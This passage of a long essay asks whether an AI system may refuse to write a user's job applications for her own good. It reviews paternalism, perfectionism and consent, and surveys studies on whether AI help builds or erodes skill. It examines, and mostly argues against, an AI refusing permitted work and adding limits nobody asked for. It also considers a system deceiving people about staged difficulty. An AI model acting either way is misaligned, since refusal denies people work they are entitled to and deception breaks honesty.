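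When the system has mixed reasons for refusing to write Mara's letter, it helps to imagine that she already writes excellent applications and simply can't be bothered. The employer's rule would still apply, but she would have nothing left to learn. If the system would write the letter in that case, then its actual refusal was for her own good.

The amount of pressure also matters. Sunstein notes that a requirement becomes strongly coercive when an institution attaches it to something people can't easily give up, such as a job or a driving licence. The system's help is also hard to give up, since Mara has nobody else to ask.

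A milder approach would be to ask Mara whether she wants to learn or just wants the letters. Sunstein uses the term "simplified active choosing" for asking people whether they want to choose or accept a default, and he likes it because they remain free to say no. He admits that it still imposes on people who didn't want to be asked. Asking Mara once, before the first letter, is a small imposition, but asking her before every letter would be a way of wearing her down.

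Existing guidance for AI assistants is mixed. Under the model specification in *SIGMA* (2026), an assistant should treat users as intelligent adults, point out risks they may have missed, and then respect their choice. It would warn Mara that she may need the skill and then write the letter. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well assistants support their users' agency, also scores them on encouraging learning. An assistant loses seven points for giving a complete solution and four for failing to ask guiding questions. This scoring makes sense for a student who wants to understand algebra, but Mara hasn't asked for a lesson. An assistant that pushed her hard toward one could lose eight points in a separate category, which covers leaving important decisions to the user.

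### The case for developing people

A perfectionist can accept that the refusal is paternalistic and still defend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) explains that perfectionists consider some things good in themselves, whether or not anyone desires or enjoys them. Some identify these goods with the development of human nature, especially reason. Others list them, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism* (2021) includes achieving difficult goals among the goods perfectionists have traditionally recognised. On either view, Mara could be worse off for never learning to speak for herself in writing, even if she never missed it.

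Much of the case for pushing people to grow comes from Mill. In *On Liberty* he compares judgment to a muscle, which grows only with use, and says that someone who lets others plan her life needs no faculty except imitation. Sunstein reads this as a form of perfectionism, since Mill values free choice partly for the kind of people it produces. Mill did not conclude that anyone should force adults to exercise their faculties. But a system that did everything people asked could leave them few occasions to do so, and a perfectionist would count that as a loss even if every user were satisfied.

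In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the best-known modern defence of liberal perfectionism, Joseph Raz argues that autonomy is central to a good life. To be autonomous, a person needs certain mental abilities, a range of worthwhile options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. A government may therefore help people acquire these abilities and keep good options available, but coercing them toward a good life damages the independence that such a life requires. Raz's view strongly supports the system's offer to comment on Mara's drafts, but gives much less support to its refusal to do anything else.

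Perfectionists also face a practical limit, because many of the goods they value depend on self-direction. For this reason, Kant thought nobody could have a duty to perfect another person. The system can get Mara to produce a letter by refusing, but it can't make her care whether the letter is good, and she may just copy an old one. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) cites research on reactance, the tendency to resist when one feels pushed, as a reason for assistants to avoid heavy-handed guidance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that perfectionists can still create conditions in which people are likely to develop themselves. For Mara, that might mean paying her rent while she practises.

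Liberal critics object to ranking lives. John Rawls argued that people who reason carefully and in good faith will still disagree about what makes a life good, so political power should rest on grounds they could all accept. Gerald Gaus based a similar conclusion on respect for persons. If the system pushes Mara toward an ideal she has reasonably rejected, it treats its own view of how to live as having authority over hers.

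*Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* defends a moderate perfectionism against Gaus's argument. On this view, a state can promote many valuable ways of life without relying on a controversial ranking of them. Libraries and evening classes fit that description well, but the refusal doesn't, because it ranks being able to write one's own letters above having a free spring. People can also ignore a library more easily than the only helper they have.

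Perfectionists can reply that a system that writes every letter on request isn't neutral either, because it will produce a population that can't write letters. Neutral liberals usually answer that they require only the reasons for a policy to be neutral, since no policy has neutral effects. This is a fair answer, but it commits them to accepting a widespread loss of ability as long as the system didn't aim to cause it.

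This dispute would matter much less if the people under pressure had asked for it. They might have agreed to the pressure beforehand or written it into the goals they gave the system, or they might want to be different from how they are.

### Agreeing in advance

Suppose that a year before the warehouse closed, Mara told the system never to do anything for her that she could learn to do herself. In refusing, the system would then be following her own instruction. People already restrain themselves in this way. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, describe software that stops people from sending messages while drunk by making them solve a simple maths problem first. They think such restraints are permissible because the person sets them up herself, against specific behaviour she can foresee, and because they are limited in length and scope. Mara's instruction doesn't meet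 these conditions, because it covers almost anything and never ends. A narrower one, under which she drafts the first three applications and the system writes the rest if she asks, would meet them.

But it is hard to see why what Mara wanted last year should override what she wants now. The drunk man will agree the next morning that he wasn't thinking clearly, but Mara is sober. Since giving the instruction, she has lost her job and learned how tiring a day of dealing with landlords and lenders can be. A long programme of self-improvement makes the problem worse, because it is meant to change the person. After five years of it, she may have good reasons for stopping that she could not have understood at the start.

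If Mara can cancel the instruction whenever she likes, it hardly binds her, but if she can never cancel it, the system will end up enforcing a wish she no longer holds. Sunstein allows that some choices not to choose may be impermissible because they give away a person's freedom, with selling oneself into slavery as the extreme case. A permanent instruction as broad as Mara's is at least a step in that direction.

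A waiting period is a reasonable compromise. Mara could cancel at any time, but the cancellation would take effect the next day. This would hold her to the plan through a bad evening but release her if she had really changed her mind. It would also release her if she still felt lazy in the morning, and the system would have to accept that.

### Wanting to want something

The system might instead appeal to the kind of person Mara now wants to be. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished people's desires from their desires about those desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also wish they didn't want it. Similarly, Mara may want the letters done while wishing she were someone who would sit down and write them.

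London and Heidari draw a related distinction between a person's considered values and other preferences she acts on. A conflict between the two is harmless when she is choosing a pencil, but when the choice is momentous, London and Heidari call it a breakdown in her agency. If Mara's request is such a breakdown, a system that holds her to her values could claim to support her agency.

However, people can want to want something without agreeing that anyone may make them do it. Plenty of people wish they enjoyed running, but they would still be angry if a bus driver put them off two stops early to make them run the rest of the way. Mara's wish gives the system a reason to offer help with writing, and perhaps to mention it again, but not permission to refuse her.

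The system would also have to know what Mara wants to want. If it asks, she may give the respectable answer, or one she learned from her parents or from years of talking to the system. These wishes also don't always favour effort. Sunstein describes people with a second-order desire not to choose, and Mara might wish she could hand over a chore without feeling guilty. A system that counts only her wish for self-improvement as her deeper wish is applying its own perfectionism and treating it as hers.

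### Goals that people write themselves

Mara could avoid some of this guesswork by writing her goals down. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) recommend something like this for AI systems in general. The group includes researchers at universities and at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that developers have concentrated on preventing harm and should also build systems that actively help people flourish. They recognise that such systems could easily become paternalistic. They distinguish consented guidance, in which a user authorises the system to help her act in line with her higher-order goals, from technocratic imposition, in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals for her.

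They compare guidance that users have consented to with hiring a lawyer or doctor, who knows more than the client and steers her but leaves the final decision to her. Users could also decline the guidance and have a system that simply follows instructions. If Mara writes that she wants to find work by summer and to manage without help next time, the system has some basis for making her draft the letters. If she instead writes that she wants to find work and keep her evenings for her choir, it should write them for her.

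London and Heidari offer a way to judge whether help benefits someone by her own life plan. They build on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which assesses how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. In their model,

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

where *x* is a person's resources, *s* the conditions of her society, *c* her own characteristics, including her skills, and *f* the use she makes of them all. The result, *b*, is a list of what she does and is, and *Q* is the set of all such lists open to her. Her values, *v*, give each list a separate score for each of her life goals. The scores are never added together, because people may not be able to measure everything they care about on one scale. One option beats another only if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. The options that nothing beats form a set, *M*, which contains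 the best lives open to her by her own standards.

Anyone who deals with her must leave her something at least as good, on every goal, as each option in *M*. To count as advancing her life plan, they must also give her something better than at least one of those options. A separate rule protects a minimum of health, bodily safety and other fundamental capabilities, whatever her plans are.

Suppose Mara wants a good job and free evenings. Having the system write her letters scores 6 for the job and 8 for the evenings. Writing them herself with its comments prepares her better for interviews and scores 7 and 4. Neither option scores higher on both goals, so both are in *M*. If the system refuses to write the letters, it removes the first option and leaves none that gives her as much free time, so the refusal fails the test. If a good job were her only goal, the refusal would pass, because the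 option it removed would be worse by her own standard.

The result also depends on the starting point. Suppose that without any system Mara would write alone, with scores of 5 and 4. A system that offers only comments then improves her position. But London and Heidari count an AI system among a person's resources if she can access it. This suggests that help from a system that serves everybody is already one of Mara's options, and that the refusal takes something from her.

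They do allow some paternalism. In their example, two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one absent-mindedly steps onto a train going the wrong way. The other pulls him off. This is justified because she knows where he wants to go, he is missing a fact that would change his choice, there is no time to tell him, and a tug on the arm is minor compared with taking the wrong train. This justification doesn't apply to the system. It had plenty of time to tell Mara that she would need the skill, and she still wanted the letters after it told her.

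The model is less useful for judging growth over a lifetime. London and Heidari hold a person's values fixed and look only at the period when she uses the AI system. Learning takes longer, and it changes her skills and often what she cares about. A woman who starts writing letters to get a job may find that she likes writing. The model would count the evenings she lost but leave out an interest she didn't yet have. A perfectionist will object to that omission, but it also keeps the system from justifying pressure on her now by values it predicts she will have later.

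The model also gives teaching no priority over other kinds of help. The system could write the letters, which would add to Mara's resources, or teach her, which would change her characteristics. It could also persuade employers to stop asking for letters, which would change the conditions of her society. London and Heidari say that choosing among these is always an ethical question.

The main weakness of written goals is that someone has to interpret them. If Mara writes that she wants to be more independent, she might mean only job applications, or cooking and tax returns as well, and the system will decide which. Laukkonen and colleagues want future models to resist a user's short-term preferences, when needed, if these conflict with her stated long-term goals. That gives a lot of power to whoever decides which requests are only short-term preferences. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge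 this difficulty, and list as unresolved the question of when a system may resist a user's stated wants for the sake of her longer-term flourishing.

Developers also make many choices before any user writes a goal. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest training models on more material that shows people flourishing, and somebody has to select it. As a safeguard, they propose having many models, communities and centres of oversight, so that no one institution's values reach everyone. A single worldwide system would remove that safeguard, and Mara couldn't take her goals to a different system. She could still cross out a goal, and the system could be required to name the goal behind each refusal so that she could dispute how the system interpreted it.

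### Difficulty kept in place on purpose

If Mara agrees to write the letters, she may still wonder whether there is any point, since the system could write them in seconds. For now there is some point, because the skill would be useful if the system failed. But if the system never failed, the difficulty would exist only because the system left it there. Whether withholding help teaches people anything is a separate question, on which there is experimental evidence.

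The philosopher Bernard Suits considered a world like this in his dialogue *The Grasshopper*. As the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) describes it, machines read people's minds and supply whatever they wish for, so anyone who wants a house only has to think of one. Nobody has to do anything to get what they want, and the only activity left is playing games. Suits defines games as activities in which people voluntarily accept artificial obstacles. A golfer, for example, uses clubs to get the ball into the hole when she could carry it there and drop it in.

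On this account, an obstacle can keep its worth even if someone could remove it, since any obstacle in a game could be removed. Chess is good evidence for this. Computers have beaten the best human players for decades, and millions of people still play, knowing that a phone could find them a better move.

But players accept the obstacles in a game, whereas Mara wants a job and has no interest in getting one the hard way. A system that refuses to help her imposes an obstacle she has not accepted.

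Nick Bostrom takes the problem further in *Deep Utopia*. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, he imagines a world where people no longer need effort even to improve themselves. Tiny robots could exercise their bodies while they slept, and AI systems could edit new skills into their brains. A system that could give Mara the skill overnight would have no reason to make her practise, unless the practice itself was good for her. Bostrom suggests that AI could design challenges for people in such a world, which he calls artificial purpose. The Cognitive Revolution's interview *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom* compares these challenges to the goals and constraints of video games.

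Some people would find this pointless, and the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning explains why. He thinks a meaningful life must be directed toward the good in a way that actually produces value, which nobody could do if all human effort were redundant. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, and that a life full of beauty and pleasure might make up for some lack of meaning. Hammerton takes this reply seriously but points out that Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure against meaning. The reply also makes it harder to justify a system that pushes people, because if appreciation is enough for a meaningful life, people can have one without staged challenges.

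Staged difficulty also creates a problem when someone fails. If the system would quietly find Mara a job whenever her letters didn't work, her writing wouldn't determine whether she got one. For the success to be hers, the system must let her lose a job when her letter fails, even if its own letter would have won it. That is fine in chess, where losing only wastes an evening, but it is a lot to ask of someone who didn't choose the challenge and whose rent depends on the result.

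The system could hide the staging, so that people believed their efforts were necessary. Suits's Grasshopper fears that most people would not think life worth living unless they believed they were doing something useful, and a perfectionist might conclude that people are better off not knowing. But the system would then have to keep deceiving people about the main activity of their lives. This would also remove what makes a game worth playing in Suits's sense, since nobody can voluntarily accept an obstacle as artificial while believing it is real.

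### Someone who says no

Pavel is forty-four and cleans buses at night. The system judges that he could qualify as an engineer in four years, and it has offered to teach him and replace any wages he loses. He tried the course for a month, did well and stopped. He likes the quiet of the depot, his card game on Fridays and his sister's children. He isn't depressed or short of money, and he understands what he is turning down.

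Mill would let the system argue with the man and then leave him alone. Under Sunstein's approach, the system could ask whether he wants to hear about the course again and accept his answer. A liberal who wants the system to be neutral would say that it should not have favoured engineering at all, and should help just as readily with the card game.

Perfectionists disagree about Pavel. Those who want each person to develop human nature as far as possible will think he is wasting his talent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theory on which greater achievements count for more, which would put the most pressure on the most talented people. Those who think a successful life needs only enough friendship, knowledge and other goods can accept that Pavel has enough. Raz would have the system keep the course open and make sure Pavel has other good options, but would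 not let it make the depot unpleasant to move him.

None of the three kinds of consent gives the system much basis for pushing Pavel. He never asked it to hold him to a plan. If he had, it could make him wait a day before quitting the engineering course, but would then have to let him quit. It could ask whether he wishes he were more ambitious, and if he said he sometimes does, it could offer to help but not insist. Under consented guidance, it would work on the goals he has written down, which are about Fridays and the children. In London and Heidari's model, the course would be only a weak benefit, because it would give him a new option without advancing anything he values.

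The maximising perfectionist is therefore nearly alone in wanting the system to keep pushing, and even he must admit it can't make Pavel care about engineering. The others would still differ over how often it may raise the subject. A question once a year takes Pavel a few seconds to answer, but if he has asked the system to stop, even that overrides his choice. The system can respect his request and still leave the course open in case he wants it at fifty.

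## Does help from AI build ability or wear it away?

The system leaves Mara's job applications to her because it expects that she will get better at writing them if she does the work herself and it comments. Researchers have tested whether people learn more this way in experiments with today's assistants, though the results can't settle the moral question of whether the system may refuse to do more. Most of the experiments last an hour or less, and they concern fractions or entrance tests more often than letters. They suggest that, over short periods, people learn when an AI system leaves the work to them and comments on it, and that they often learn less when it gives them the answer.

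### What people can do once the help stops

A letter that the system writes for Mara shows how well the system writes. To find out what she has learned, someone has to take the help away and ask her for another letter. Psychologists therefore distinguish performance, which is how well a person does during practice, from learning, which is the change that lasts afterwards. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, expresses learning as

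Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

where *K*₀ is what a person can do unaided before she starts using an AI system, and *K*₁ is what she can do unaided after using it for a while. The quality of the work she produces with help is a separate quantity, *Y*, and a rise in *Y* does not show that *K* has risen too.

Suppose Mara and her former colleague Jonas both write letters that an employer would mark 4 out of 10. For a month the system writes Mara's letters, which earn 9, while Jonas writes his own and slowly improves. Then each writes one alone, and Jonas gets 6 while Mara gets 4. She is now the weaker writer because she missed the practice he had, but her own ability hasn't declined. If she had got 3, that would be deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Researchers who test people only at the end can't distinguish missed learning from deskilling.

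Help can raise *Y* while leaving *K*₁ lower than it would have been, because people often learn from the laborious parts of a task. To add 2/3 and 1/4, a student has to remember that the denominators must match, find 12, convert both fractions and notice if the result looks wrong. Psychologists call such obstacles "desirable difficulties", which make practice slower and more frustrating but often help people remember more. If an assistant supplies the answer, 11/12, the student avoids the tedium but gets no practice in recalling the method or checking the result.

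### Fifteen minutes with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In each experiment, one group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar, while a control group had no AI at any point. For the fraction problems, the model already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared, and everyone did three more problems alone. The whole session took about 15 minutes. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and participants could skip any problem, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

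The first experiment had 12 practice problems on fractions. With GPT-5 available, the AI group solved more of them than the control group and skipped fewer. On the test, the AI group solved 57 per cent of the problems and the control group 74 per cent. The AI group also skipped 20 per cent of the test problems, compared with 11 per cent for the control group.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this comparison. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, but such people in the AI group could pass that check by copying. After all exclusions, the control group had lost 43 of its 163 members and the AI group 6 of its 191.

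This flaw could explain the entire gap. Random assignment should have put about the same share of weak participants in each group, so about 44 of the 185 people left in the AI group would probably have been dropped if they had worked alone. If all 44 scored zero on the test, the other 141 would have averaged about 75 per cent, slightly above the control group. The 44 probably didn't all score zero, since one of the test problems was easy, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gap comes from using AI.

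The second experiment, with 667 people, corrected the flaw. Everyone first did three easy fraction problems without help. Liu and colleagues used those results and an attention check to decide whom to exclude, and dropped nearly equal shares of the two groups, 11.7 and 12.9 per cent. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions it had already seen, so that both groups lost something before the test. This time the AI group solved 71 per cent of the test problems and the control group 77 per cent, a difference of about one correct answer for every five or six people. The effect is much smaller than in the first experiment, and more believable. A similar gap remained among people who had solved all three easy problems, although the group sizes reported for that analysis don't quite match the reported exclusions.

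The AI group skipped 10 per cent of the test problems and the control group 7 per cent. If AI had no effect on skipping, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in four, so the second experiment does not establish that AI makes people give up. Liu and colleagues suggest that the average hides an effect on some users. When they asked how people had used GPT-5, 61 per cent said mainly for answers, 27 per cent said for hints or clarification, and 12 per cent said they hadn't used it. Those who used it mainly for answers solved 65 per cent of the test problems and skipped 13 per cent, while those who used it for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent.

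Participants chose for themselves how to use the model, so we can't conclude that asking for hints protects people. Those who asked for hints may have been keener or better at fractions from the start. All the groups did about equally well on the three easy problems, but such a short test could miss a real difference. The people who ignored GPT-5 worked without AI, just as the control group did, yet they solved 89 per cent of the test problems, compared with the control group's 77 per cent. Their lead probably reflects keenness or ability they already had, and the same may be true of the people who took hints.

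The third experiment tested 201 participants on reading questions like those in the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after five practice questions. The AI group solved 76 per cent of the test questions and the control group 89 per cent. The AI group skipped 8 per cent and the control group 1 per cent, counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. Both differences were statistically significant. The evidence that AI makes people give up therefore comes mainly from this small experiment and the flawed first one.

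Missed practice is the simplest explanation for the results on fractions. The control group had worked through 11 or 12 similar problems alone, with the correct solution shown after each mistake, and one of the three test problems was identical to a practice problem. This explanation fits the reading experiment less well, because answering five questions is unlikely to make an adult a better reader. Liu and colleagues think that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they are capable of. They didn't test either idea. Participants knew that GPT-5 would be unavailable for some problems but not when, and some may simply have been annoyed to lose it. They were tested immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

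### A chatbot that answers and one that hints

To compare hints with answers fairly, Bastani and colleagues (2025) assigned about a thousand high-school students practising mathematics to one of three groups. One group used a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, one used a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and one had no AI. Fan reports that the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent compared with no AI, but lowered scores on a later exam without help by 17 per cent. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent, and its users did not do detectably worse on the exam than students who had practised without AI.

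The hints seem to have prevented most or all of the harm, but the students did not come away with an advantage as large as the one they had in practice. Fan cautions that the result only suggests that better design can prevent the harm, since a trial can miss a small deficit. Both versions used the same model, so developers can change how an assistant helps without building a new model.

Results vary widely among the other trials in Fan's review. In the one closest to Mara's letters, Y. Fan, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave some of 117 students ChatGPT for an essay. Those students wrote better essays but did not learn detectably more about the subject. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied professional software engineers learning to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish the work significantly faster.

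In Contractor and Reyes (2026), by contrast, students with access to an assistant scored 0.27 of a standard deviation higher on a test taken without it, and they kept most of that gain a week later. The gain was concentrated among students who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains when it was removed. As in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, the students had chosen how to use the assistant, so the type of use may not have caused this difference. But the overall gain came from a randomised comparison, which shows that access to an assistant does not always make people learn less.

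### How scaffolding works

Teachers use a method called scaffolding to help learners without giving them the answer. They fit their help to what a learner cannot yet do and withdraw it as the learner improves.

With Mara, the system would start by asking for a short letter written without help, to see what she can already do. Suppose her sentences are clear, but she lists her duties at the warehouse without mentioning anything she achieved. The system then sets her a task slightly beyond her present ability, such as rewriting one paragraph for a particular employer, and lets her try before it comments. If she gets stuck, it gives her only as much help as she needs to continue. It might ask what went wrong with deliveries before she took over the desk. If that doesn't help, it could show her a paragraph about someone else's job, and only after that suggest a sentence for hers. She finishes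 the paragraph herself. With the next letter, the system waits longer and comments on less. Some weeks later, she writes to a different kind of employer without help, and that letter shows whether the teaching has worked.

Each step can go wrong. Without the first letter, the system may spend a week teaching Mara to write clear sentences, which she can already do. If it helps too much, she will copy, and if it helps too little, she may not know what to do next. In a semester-long trial that Fan reviews, Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback. The odds that a student would revise were about three times as high with specific directions as with prompts to reflect, and a mixture of the two worked best. If the system never reduces its help, Mara may write well only while it is commenting, and this won't become apparent until the comments stop.

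### Trials in which AI taught well

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a test of guided questioning on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. When a pupil got a mathematics question wrong, the Eedi learning platform offered either a ready-made hint or an online chat. In some chats, an experienced teacher wrote the messages. In others, LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted them, and a teacher approved, edited or replaced each one. The model received the pupil's wrong answer and a description of the likely misunderstanding, and was told to ask questions without revealing the solution.

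More than nine in ten pupils got the same question right on a second try after a chat with either LearnLM or a teacher, compared with 65 per cent after a ready-made hint. A better measure of learning is the first question of the next unit, which pupils answered before getting any help with it. Pupils got it right 66.2 per cent of the time after a chat with LearnLM, 60.7 per cent after a chat with a teacher, and 56.2 per cent after a hint.

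LearnLM's advantage of 5.5 percentage points over teachers has a 95 per cent interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so the true difference could be a slight disadvantage or a large advantage. The trial gives much stronger evidence that chats with LearnLM taught more than ready-made hints did.

Teachers also reviewed LearnLM's drafts before sending them to pupils. They sent 76 per cent with no change or a change of one or two characters, but many of their other edits prevented problems. About 44 per cent of the edits adjusted the pace, often because a pupil was losing patience with the questions. One teacher described children who had found the answer, understood it and wanted to leave, while the drafts kept asking them to explain. The trial can't show how many of these pupils would have given up with an unsupervised model. It also can't show the effect of a whole term with LearnLM, because the same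 pupils had both kinds of chat.

In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), AI systems taught without a supervising teacher. The 2,383 participants took a mathematics or verbal test modelled on the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate study. They then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching educational videos on other subjects. The AI tutors planned lessons around each student's mistakes and wrote practice problems. Participants then took a second test with new questions and no help.

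Students with AI tutors gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. They gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more. Northcutt and colleagues count two methods as equivalent if the whole interval lies within 4.09 points of zero. That margin is generous, at two-thirds of the AI tutors' advantage over videos, but the interval falls well inside it. The mathematics results also met this standard on their own, but the verbal results, where human tutors had the highest average gain, did not.

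*StudentBench* shows that an hour with an AI tutor is better than an hour without studying, but not that it is better than an hour of practising alone, which is closer to what the control groups did in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Computing for the cheapest AI tutor cost about seven cents a session, so a system that served the whole world could probably afford to teach people instead of just giving them answers.

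The trial most like the help Mara was offered concerns a different skill, comforting others. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 American adults hold three four-minute written conversations with an AI system playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. The participants did all the comforting. Between conversations, some received comments from an AI coach, some watched two short videos of a human coach, some received both, and the rest received nothing.

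Participants scored points for inviting the other person to say more, acknowledging feelings and showing understanding. They lost points for giving unsolicited advice, talking about themselves or brushing feelings aside. The AI coach raised scores by 0.98 standard deviations, the videos by 0.55, and the two together by 1.26. The control group held just as many conversations, so the gains came from the coaching and not from practice alone. Coached participants rarely copied whole phrases the coach had recommended.

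These averages make the effect sound more widespread than it was. Only 22 per cent of the people with the AI coach improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 3 per cent of the control group. The coach also taught the behaviours that earned a higher score. A language model did the scoring, although human judges usually agreed with it about which of two conversations was better when the scores were far apart. Participants had only one session, with a simulated partner, so nobody knows whether they were better at comforting a friend a month later.

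Kumar and colleagues also found that people were poor judges of their own skill. Participants said they had done well at showing understanding after 87 per cent of conversations, but the scoring model rated them that well in only 9 per cent. The model's scoring may have been too strict, but participants' self-ratings also had almost no relation to their scores. Teachers therefore have good reason to watch learners try before deciding what help they need.

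In all three trials, learners received help fitted to their own mistakes and did much of the work themselves, and researchers measured what they could do without further help. None of the trials varied these parts of scaffolding one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most. None tested gradual withdrawal of help either, which may be the most important part for a system that people would live with for decades. Kumar and colleagues offered full coaching after each practice conversation, and the tutors in *StudentBench* taught for an hour and then stopped. With LearnLM, a pupil who made fewer mistakes got less help, but the researchers did not compare this with help that stayed constant.

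The trials also gave people an AI system set up to teach, whereas in ordinary use people can ask for the answer. Fan cites an analysis in which Anthropic classed about 47 per cent of 574,740 student conversations as direct requests with little further engagement. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced learning modes in 2025, but Fan found no evaluation published by mid-2026 of whether people learn more by using them.

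### Experts who already had the skill

Mara could write a job application eleven years ago, so the system may be trying to restore an ability she has partly lost. Most of the experiments involve people who are still learning, so they provide little evidence about such losses. The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

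Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared only examinations done without it, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

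Missed adenomas can be fatal, so even weak evidence of deskilling deserves attention. But the study was observational, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. For example, if doctors preferred to use the software on patients they were worried about, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas, and the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors were as skilled as ever. Seasonal changes could also have contributed.

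*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations that found a polyp, a growth in the bowel, of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before the software, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software and was 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

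Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once doctors go back to working without the software. If so, regular periods without help might be enough to preserve a skill, though neither study tested this. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have come to rely on the software, since it hardly changed how many polyps they found. The trial could also have missed a modest loss of skill, especially among the less experienced doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

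### Years and whole lives

Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, the longest stated delay among the trials that Fan describes. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. A gap that lasts six weeks is more serious than one measured minutes after a sidebar disappears, but six weeks is still very short compared with a school career.

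Larger and longer records exist, but they are harder to interpret. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions on an online mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the problems it could easily solve. Their later scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. This is consistent with students copying more and learning less, although other changes in those years may have contributed. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. But doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

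Fan found no study of meaningful size that links what people ask general-purpose assistants over time to what the same people can later do alone. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but these show only what people asked for and don't measure learning. The experiments do measure it, but in far fewer people and mostly over short periods.

The results of the short experiments can't simply be extrapolated to a lifetime. Small losses could accumulate, because a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra a few years later. They could also shrink, as people discover which tasks they can safely hand over, or relearn a skill quickly when they need it. People may also use the time they save to learn something else. A test of fractions would show only the loss, so a study of whole lives would have to measure many abilities, including ones with no standard test,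 such as dealing with a hostile official or running a household on very little money.

Fan proposes assigning learners at random to receive answers, hints, comments on their attempts or an evaluation of them. Researchers would then test them without help, after a delay and on unfamiliar problems, and follow some of them across several courses. This could settle much of the disagreement about effects over the next few years. To learn about effects over whole lives, researchers would also need to compare people who grew up with such help to people who grew up without it. They could still start that comparison today, but it would be impossible if one system had looked after everyone since birth. The system could withdraw its help from some people for a while and see how they managed, but that would not show what they could have learned to do if they had grown up without it.

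## When is depending on the system bad for a person?

If the system always writes Mara's job applications, she may lose the ability to write one herself, and she would then depend on it for that task. Someone who is able to spend the evening without the system but can't bear to also depends on it. Neither kind of dependence is necessarily bad. Mara also depends on her dentist and on the people who keep the water running, and no one expects her to do their work herself.

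Care ethics is a branch of moral philosophy that starts from the relationship between people who need care and people who give it. It treats dependence as a normal part of life. The American philosopher Eva Kittay argues in *Love's Labor* (1999) that theories of justice go wrong when they treat society as an agreement among independent adults. Everyone spends years in someone else's care, and some people need it all their lives, including Kittay's daughter, who has severe cognitive disabilities. Alasdair MacIntyre draws on Aristotle to reach a similar view in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). He points out that people learn to think for themselves only because parents and teachers look after and correct them, and that they go on needing friends to catch their mistakes.

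If Kittay and MacIntyre are right, the system has no reason to treat Mara's self-sufficiency as an end in itself. But they write mostly about dependence on other people, who have needs too. A friend who helps Mara this year may need her help next year, and Kittay thinks society owes support to carers. The system will never need care itself. If it met everyone's needs, Mara would be well looked after but might find that nobody needed her, and a test of her skills would not reveal that loss.

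### Giving up one ability and keeping the rest

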